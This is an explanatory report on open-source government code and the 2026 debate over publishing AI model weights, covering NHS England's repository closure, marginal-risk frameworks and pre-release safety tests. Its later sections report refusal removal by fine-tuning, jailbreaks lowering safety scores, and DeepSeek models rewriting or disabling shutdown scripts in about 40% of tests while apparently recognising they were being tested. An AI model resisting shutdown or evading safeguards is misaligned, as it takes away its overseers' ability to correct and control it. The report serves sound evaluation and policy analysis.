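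Teams must clearly mark and archive any code they no longer maintain. If a team can't meet the standard, its leaders should provide more staff or retire the system. They may consider an exception only once the system meets the standard, so a shortage of programmers is not a reason to close the code.

GDS's process is more demanding than the one in M-25-21. Under M-25-21, an American agency can keep code closed by citing an identifiable risk, without describing an attacker or setting a date to reconsider the decision.

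### Whether closing code makes a system safer

NHS England was right that source code can help an attacker. GDS accepts that access to it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may increase this advantage. An attacker who has the code can use an AI model to go straight to the part that checks passwords, instead of having to send requests to a running service and infer what happens inside. The code may also reveal which outside components a service uses, so an attacker can look for known flaws in them.

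But closing a repository doesn't remove the flaws. Harbuz's warning also concerned software used well beyond the NHS, and anyone could still examine a widely used component after NHS England hid its own code.

Another problem with closing the repositories is that attackers can probably still get copies of NHS code from April 2026. Eden helped to back up every NHS repository before the deadline, and the licences allow other people to republish the code. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes a volunteer who keeps a public list of deleted British government repositories, along with copies.

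Closure still hides new programs and later changes, because these copies are not updated when NHS England changes its own code. Old code that is still running remains visible in the copies, including any flaw that was there in April and has not been fixed in the service.

A short closure might therefore be useful if a team knows of a serious flaw in code that few people have copied, and uses the extra time to fix it. That is a much narrower measure than making every repository private. Some of the withdrawn code was for vaccination and screening services, where an attack could do real harm, but some calculated health statistics. Hiding a statistical script does little to protect patients, and it prevents researchers from checking the calculation.

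Outside scrutiny also clearly helped here, because Harbuz's group found flaws and reported them. The same episode supports NHS England's concern, since a criminal with a similar model might have found them first. GDS points out that defenders can use AI tools too. NHS staff can still scan their own code when the repository is private, but outsiders can't scan it for them.

Neither NHS England nor GDS published a measurement of the extra risk from making code public. NHS England's instruction gave no estimate, and GDS cites "user research" for its view of what drives attacks but doesn't describe that research. A useful experiment would give an AI model a set of running services, with the source code for only some of them, and compare how long it took to find working attacks with and without the code.

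The history of individual projects can't replace such an experiment. The contact-tracing app may have avoided trouble because it was well built or because security experts gave it unusual attention. Similarly, if nobody attacks NHS England's services in 2027, that won't show that closing the code worked, since nobody knows what would have happened if it had stayed open.

### What British public bodies have done since

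NHS England had described the restriction as temporary, but according to Näder it had not reversed its decision by late November. GDS had warned that closure can become permanent, because private code drifts from the standard needed for publication and becomes harder to reopen.

GDS apparently can't force NHS England to change its decision. OpenSSF says that enforcement of its standards is inconsistent and that NHS England has considerable independence. Eden has suggested giving GDS the power to veto such decisions.

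Public pressure has also been limited. An independent petition had more than 2,000 signatures by mid-May, but an official petition, *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source* (Beedell, 2026), had only 101 in June. It needs 10,000 by 10 December for the government to respond.

Other parts of government still publish code. In *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* (Stevens, 2026), a lead developer at Britain's housing ministry explains why the ministry released the code for its system that manages data from Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that houses refugees. Other public bodies can reuse the code instead of paying for the same work again. The ministry released it in September, four months after the GDS guidance. Like the invented hospital, the ministry could publish the program and keep the records private.

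### X's recommendation code

The NHS dispute is mainly about whether published code helps attackers. The case of the social network X instead concerns how much the public can learn from code alone.

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that selects posts for users' "For You" feeds. It withheld the trained weights and the training data, saying it wanted to protect users' safety and privacy. It also left out the advertising code and some of the abuse-detection code.

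The published material explained the basic calculation. For each post, a model estimated the chance that a user would take certain actions, such as liking it or replying. The program multiplied each chance by a fixed number and added the results:

score = (multiplier 1 × chance of action 1) + (multiplier 2 × chance of action 2) + …

In April 2023 the multipliers were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. Even a 0.1% chance of a report would subtract 0.369 and make the score negative.

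Outsiders could see from this how much the company prioritised replies over likes, because a likely reply counted 27 times as much as an equally likely like. But they couldn't calculate the chances of either for a real post without the model's weights and information about the user, so they couldn't tell from the code whether the feed favoured angry posts or one political party.

Readers also found labels in the code that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it had used the labels only for statistics, and it removed them. Because the code was public, people could ask about the labels, but they couldn't check Twitter's answer against the system's actual behaviour.

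In January 2026 X published the code for a replacement system, built around a model related to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. According to its documentation, the developers had removed all hand-designed features and most of the hand-written rules. The model learns what to recommend from users' past behaviour. The initial release included neither the trained weights of the production model nor the values of the multipliers. Outsiders could learn less about the system's priorities from this code than from the earlier release, because more of its behaviour depended on the weights.

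Neither release can prove that X's computers run the same code, either. To find out how the feed behaves, researchers have to compare what different accounts see, which they can do without the code. X could make this easier without publishing its weights by letting researchers submit invented users and posts to the model and get back the scores. They could then change one detail at a time, such as the party a post supports, and check whether the score changed.

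## Arguments for and against publishing capable model weights

X kept its weights private, which mainly affects people who want to check how its feed works. The weights of a capable language model are useful to almost anyone, including people who want to break into computers, so the arguments for and against publishing them are both stronger than for most application code. Much of the debate is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

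### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They tried the steps on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding security flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
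|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need to find only one flaw | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
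| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use of open models | Users can fine-tune an open model on one person's pictures, and several incidents had caused clear harm |
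| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Nobody can withdraw the general models, but sites can remove versions made for this purpose |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to good tools, and the balance doesn't change dramatically | People will go on misusing existing models even if future ones have robust safeguards |

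The researchers concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. Their conclusion about security flaws needs rechecking because, two years later, NHS England closed its repositories in response to Mythos, a model that is good at finding such flaws. The closure casts doubt on the assumption in step 6, but it doesn't show that published weights have led to attacks, since Mythos is not an open-weight model.

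The result also depends on the baseline. A language model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds nothing if the alternative is a web search. If the alternative is hosted access to the same model, an assessor has to check how well the provider's guardrails work, because they can fail too.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the dangers, but they lacked the comparison needed to show that open models had increased them. That gap doesn't show that open models are harmless either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when capabilities are advancing quickly.

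Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. It doesn't compare the risks with the benefits, account for what people lose if a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The US government took a similar approach in July 2024. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the models then available. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for specific risks, and restrict access to weights if the evidence justified it. NTIA supported publication "at this time" and acknowledged that its report gave little insight into future models. The models it considered were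 much weaker than those of 2026. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

### When each release raises the baseline

A common objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new open model makes a certain crime 5% easier than the last. A developer who compares its model only with the previous one will always find a small increase, but after 15 releases the crime will be more than twice as easy as it was originally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

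One reply is that withholding the sixteenth model wouldn't undo the release of the first fifteen. That is true, and it gives a single developer good reason to consider only what its own release adds. But a government's rules apply to the whole series, so it can compare each model with what was available on a fixed date instead of with the previous release. The framework of Kapoor and colleagues allows this because it doesn't prescribe a baseline.

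Another reply is that defences also improve. If banks get better at spotting fraud, a model that would have been dangerous in 2024 may do little harm in 2026. Tse and colleagues treat this as a race between defences and capabilities, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

Marginal risk is easiest to misuse when developers compare their model with ones that haven't been released yet. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each reasons that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds almost no risk. Both publish, and neither accounts for the harm. They would have avoided this by comparing their models only with those already public.

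### An invented decision about one release

This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A developer has a model whose release would be worth 10 to the public. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause harm of 300. A perfect test, costing 2, would show whether the model is dangerous. In a second version of the example, equivalent models are already public, so a dangerous release would add harm of only 30.

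| Choice | Added harm of 300 | Added harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5 | 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.5 |
| Test, then publish only if safe | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

The developer should test first in one case and publish immediately in the other. Testing first and publishing immediately are equally good when the added harm is 50, so the decision depends heavily on how much of the harm would happen anyway.

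The exact probability of danger matters less when the test is available. With an added harm of 300, publishing now is better than never publishing only if that probability is below 3.3%. Two experts who estimate it at 3% and 5% would disagree about that comparison, but both would choose to test first, which is the best option for any probability between about 0.7% and 80%.

If the test missed half of all dangerous models, the value of testing first would fall from 7.5 to 0.25, barely better than never publishing. A false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, because the developer loses only the release's value of 10.

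The second version also makes the questionable assumption that the benefit stays at 10. If equivalent models are already public, the new one should add less benefit as well as less harm. If its benefit also fell by nine-tenths, to 1, publishing now would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the developer shouldn't publish. Someone who argues that a model is harmless because similar ones exist has to explain what people would gain from another.

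The calculation also assumes that the developer cares equally about harm to everyone. A developer that counted only a tenth of the harm, because the rest would fall on strangers, would value publishing now at 8.5 even when the true figure was −5. This is one argument for making tests compulsory instead of leaving them to each developer.

### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became urgent after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restricting open models and sanctioning Chinese labs over alleged distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

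Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed by 2 August. Google and OpenAI initially held back but signed over the first weekend. Anthropic did not sign.

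Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He wrote that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His secondary concern was misuse of open models.

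Both sides opposed a ban and wanted targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They differed mainly on whether open weights help safety overall, a narrower disagreement than the headlines suggested.

### Competition and customer control

The letter's signatories argued that open weights let many organisations build advanced products without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. They said this increases competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications. Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

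Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious about how much open models increase competition. Open models help companies that build applications, but do little to reduce dependence on the few firms that supply chips and computing power. Developers of open models also lack the user feedback that hosted providers get, which may make it harder for them to keep up.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. If a company can't charge for a model because a similar one is free, it has less reason to invest in the next one. An article from the International Center for Law & Economics replied that Ball had misunderstood how markets create value, and recommended preserving a mix of open and closed models. Ball's argument is plausible for companies that earn their money from model access, but weaker for companies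 that sell chips or cloud services, since free models can increase demand for both.

Customer control is the least disputed benefit. An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model, and continue using it after the developer stops supporting it. Amodei accepted this point too.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. A hospital running downloaded weights would have kept its service. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can no longer stop people from using it.

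### Defenders, researchers and irreversibility

The signatories pointed out that attackers already use advanced AI and argued that defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. Amodei replied that he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Defenders benefit from good models, but a developer can give them access without publishing the weights. It could vet hospitals, banks and software maintainers and offer them hosted access first. Open weights would still help defenders whom the developer overlooks or rejects, and those who can't send confidential code to an outside company. The best choice probably depends on how many defenders a vetting scheme would miss, and neither side gave an estimate.

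The letter also claimed that openness helps researchers find faults and develop safeguards. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Kapoor and colleagues write that closed providers regularly retire models, which makes it hard to repeat earlier experiments.

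Amodei accepted that research might make open models safer, but rejected the idea that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Researchers might use an open model to find a better safeguard, which hosted providers could then install for all their users, but nobody could force people with older downloaded copies to install it.

Nobody denied that publishing weights is irreversible. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because someone can steal or misuse them, and that a few large providers would be single points of failure.

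Tse and colleagues note that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't undo publication. This is a reason to gather evidence before publishing, though not necessarily to keep a model closed forever. In the invented example, a provider that hosted the model and stopped the harm after a tenth had occurred would reduce the expected loss from 15 to 1.5. A provider can do this only if it notices the misuse, so the advantage of hosting depends on good monitoring.

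### Attack and defence in biology

The letter discussed cyberattacks but not biological weapons, which were Amodei's main example of where attackers may have the advantage. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He said defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing Covid vaccines.

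A software fix can often reach users within days, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time could therefore help attackers more, even if both groups used it equally well.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that language models add much to the risk of a biological attack. They cited two studies in which the models didn't significantly increase access to the necessary information, compared with the internet. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle and that stronger defences might come later in the process. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring companies that make DNA to check what customers order.

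The studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they can't settle the question. Amodei's argument depends on whether a current model can supply practical skills that an attacker lacks, and on whether checks on materials would stop someone who had that help. He presented no evidence on either point in the post, but argued that rigorous testing before release should answer such questions.

### What each side stood to gain

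Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, so a ban on open models would protect it from cheaper competitors. Amodei acknowledged this but wrote that it "has never been my goal". White House adviser David Sacks had suggested that safety rules could become regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep out their competitors. Testing requirements can have this effect because large companies can afford them more easily. The requirements Amodei supports would reduce the problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

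The signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells chips for running models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose, and many of the smaller companies build products on open weights. Nvidia could also lose sales under Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips out of China. OpenAI had interests on both sides, since it sells closed models and has published an open-weight one. Before signing the letter, it had joined Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open models.

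### Bans and export controls

Proposals to restrict Chinese models included banning American companies from using them and, according to an article in Lawfare, making companies liable for hosting them. Amodei objected that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would stop a law-abiding company from using Kimi K3 to sort invoices, but a hacker could still download it from a site abroad.

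A ban could still put commercial pressure on Chinese labs over distillation, or reduce American companies' dependence on them. It might also weaken American influence. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that the United States should make developing safer ones a national priority. An August article in Just Security argues that closing American open models would send users around the world to Chinese ones.

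Other proposals would encourage American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for American open-weight releases, which would legally protect developers who meet certain conditions. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

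Export controls can apply to models or to the chips that train them. Khawam argues that controls work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Another article in Just Security warns that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends judging each model separately.

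Chip controls take effect earlier, while a company is still trying to train a model. Amodei considers them the most direct way to keep China from building more powerful models than the United States. They apply equally to models that a developer plans to publish and models that it plans to supply to a military. This suits Amodei's main concern, but it makes chip controls an indirect way to reduce misuse of open weights. They also can't affect models that are already public.

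### Testing and tiered release

Amodei wants mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and whether a model behaves as its developers intended. An August article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that the industry campaign went too far if it was meant to exempt those models from duties to reduce risk. The EU's rules already work roughly this way, since providers must evaluate systemic-risk models even when the weights are public.

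Treating open and closed models alike is difficult. Testers can leave the provider's filters on when they test a closed model, because customers can't remove them. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should judge an open model by the most a skilled, well-funded group could get it to do after fine-tuning. They would also set a lower danger threshold for open models, because more people can modify them and nobody can withdraw them. Two models with the same abilities might therefore get different results on the same test, which a developer of open models could consider unfair.

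Under tiered release, test results determine who gets access to a model, and developers have options besides publishing or withholding the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They point out that without common rules, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Tse and colleagues divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights in full if the risk remains acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. For a yellow model, the developer might offer hosted access, limit downloads to approved users, or release the model in stages. For a red model, it suspends the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving vetted security partners access before publishing the weights.

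Their proposal recommends the most intensive tests for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter tests for those well below them. If closed models improve quickly, an open model with the same dangerous ability could later qualify for the lighter tests without being any safer. Fixed limits on particular abilities, which the framework includes as "red lines", would avoid this problem.

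### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
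|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

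The proposed treatment of state laws changed during the year. A draft that Roll Call (2026) covered in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) also included an override of state laws, along with a power to block models. By contrast, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

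The government can order a company to switch off a hosted model at any time, but it has to block open weights before the developer publishes them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Without such an order, any dangerous weights published in the meantime would stay public.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. For an open-weight model, a court might have to decide whether the original training or someone else's fine-tuning caused the action. A developer of open models would probably find it harder to insure against that risk than a company that controls every copy.

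### China's position

American regulators have limited power over a Chinese company that publishes weights in China. Amodei therefore argues that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too.

In a speech on 17 July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets this as an unresolved tension. The Chinese government could stop companies in China from publishing weights, so it presumably considered the risks of Kimi K3 and earlier releases acceptable.

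Webster suggests several reasons for allowing open models. They spread Chinese technology and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help startups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. Publishing is also practical for companies that don't have enough chips to serve many users while training the next model.

Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models when dissidents start using them. Webster doubts this, because China already monitors its internet closely and the most capable models can require hardware costing millions of dollars. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to prompt restrictions.

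## Experiments on models whose weights anyone can alter

Proposals for testing and tiered release assume that someone can measure how dangerous a model would be once other people have it. Some people who obtain an open-weight model will alter it. They can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it, and the model may lose little of its ability. A test of the published version can therefore show that the model refuses to help with a weapon without showing how much help it could give once altered.

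Some developers now alter their own models' weights before a release and test the result. Outside evaluators have instead compared models with and without the provider's guardrails, and other researchers are working on safeguards that would still work after the weights are altered.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how an altered version's capabilities would compare with those of models people could already use, and how much an attacker could gain by training it further.

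The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like OpenAI's from scratch. Published weights matter most to such an attacker, because someone who could train an equivalent model wouldn't need them.

The researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as hard science questions. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, and let them search the web. They didn't test for AI that improves itself, a third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training wouldn't change that.

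The comparison models were three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

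| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing procedures that aren't available online | Worse | Better |
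| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

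The extra training made much more difference in biology than in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web search. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web search helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Its failures mostly had general causes, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker examining a copy of a program offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

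### How far to trust the gpt-oss result

The comparison with other open-weight models wasn't quite fair, because the researchers altered only their own model, gpt-oss. They lacked the capacity to give the Chinese models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those. With that training, the other models would have made gpt-oss look like a smaller step, so the conclusion is more cautious. Without web search, the unaltered gpt-oss was at or near the level of some other open-weight model on most of the biology tests.

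Other limits could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The researchers had fairly little training data and gave the model only simple tools. A group with better data, or with software that divides a long task among several copies of the model, might get better results. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real task. A model that can correct a laboratory procedure has one of the skills an attacker would need, but its score doesn't show whether a novice using it could produce a weapon.

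The hacking result is narrower than the biology result. Altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on the hacking puzzles, but nobody ran the Chinese models on the same puzzles, so the result doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download.

OpenAI was also testing its own model and had commercial reasons to publish, though it worked with SecureBio on some of the biology tests and consulted outside groups. Wallace and colleagues described the extra training only in broad terms and kept the altered weights private. These precautions were sensible, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the experiment exactly.

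### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In 2026 Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly wanted to know whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge (such as chemical weapons and hacking), a broad set of other harmful requests, and prompts that combined text, images and sound in 17 languages. The last set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, so it could also detect a model that refused too much.

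Four outside organisations had access before the release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI, a safety research group, tried to get the models to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the models would scheme against their operators or sabotage their work.

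Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. These versions offered no help that existing open-weight models could not give.

This test was weaker than OpenAI's because it trained the model only to comply, which reveals its existing capabilities, and didn't try to add new ones as OpenAI had. If training on an attacker's own biology data would have made Inkling a much better assistant, the test would have missed it. The account of the Inkling test also gives conclusions without scores, so a reader can't tell whether the model was far below the strongest open-weight models or only just below.

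Depending on the area, the outside testers found either no meaningful increase in dangerous capabilities over existing open-weight models, or safeguards that weren't meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second finding is reasonable evidence about ordinary users but little evidence about attackers, who can remove the other models' safeguards too.

Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling could make harm easier without being more capable than other models, since it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. This check deserves copying, because a model that only matches the best open one could still add risk if, for example, it ran on a much cheaper computer. The company decided that Inkling's features weren't a problem, because models of similar or greater strength could already be downloaded.

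### Why the comparison is with other open-weight models

Both companies applied the marginal-risk approach to the altered model, comparing it with existing open-weight models because an attacker who couldn't get the new model could download one of those instead. OpenAI's researchers put more emphasis on the difference than in the company's earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after publication.

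A model's risk rating can depend on which other models it is compared with. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection rated the hacking risk of its open-weight model Beam as "Limited". Beam was better at hacking than every Western open-weight model, so it would have set a new high if Reflection had compared it only with those. But it didn't match the leading open-weight models overall, which are presumably Chinese. Including Chinese models is right for measuring marginal risk, because a criminal can download them as easily as American ones. However, the rating then depends partly on what Chinese companies have already published, and it could stay the same while absolute risk rose.

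For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's study partly did this by including o3, whose risk the company had already assessed against a fixed threshold. Developers that compare their models only with other open-weight models lack this check.

The standard "no worse than existing open-weight models" also became much less demanding between OpenAI's study in August 2025 and late 2026. In mid-2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released only four months earlier.

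### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Developers know their own models best, but they also want to release them. In November 2026 Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which covers the August version of the Chinese company's main open-weight model. DeepSeek paid for the assessment. According to the report, the two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests and couldn't change the findings. Concordia AI has also worked on a risk framework with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the comparison models, so it has some ties to the industry it evaluates.

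Of the assessment's 36 evaluations, 16 tested what the model could do, 13 how it tended to behave, and seven how well it withstood deliberate attacks (Le Monde Informatique, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). The evaluations covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

In all five areas, DeepSeek's model was less capable of causing harm than the best closed model and the best open-weight model. It could help people find and exploit security flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests and might help people solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA sequences. Le Monde Informatique adds that these results don't show that the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon.

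The evaluators tested the model through DeepSeek's API, with and without extra guardrails. It broke safety rules much more often without them. The results without guardrails better indicate how the model behaves when a company downloads the weights and runs them as published.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrail filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A company that runs the weights itself would have to add an equivalent filter, and an attacker running them would not add one.

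Concordia AI left the model's built-in safeguards in place. Its results without guardrails therefore describe what someone can get from an unaltered copy by prompting alone. Someone who altered the weights could probably get more harmful help than these results show. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that FAR.AI had already found the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

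Concordia AI warns that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities doesn't necessarily pose less risk in use. DeepSeek's model was less capable than its rivals and much safer than its own April version, but a customer who installed it without filters could still end up with the less safe product. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek adopted a policy in December that requires tests without guardrails before it publishes its higher-risk weights.

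### The shutdown tests

The most widely reported result came from a test of whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would let people switch it off. The model rewrote the shutdown script to prevent this in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found something similar in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

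The 40% and 39% figures are poor estimates of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown script as one more obstacle in a puzzle, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Concordia AI singles out its shutdown test as one to interpret carefully for this reason.

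The drops are more informative than the starting figures because the same model faced a similar situation with one thing changed. They also suggest that open weights matter less here than for hacking or biological weapons. Someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to remove the safeguards, but a hospital that runs a model on its own computers wants the off switch to work. The hospital would therefore want to keep its guardrails running and add a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown is allowed.

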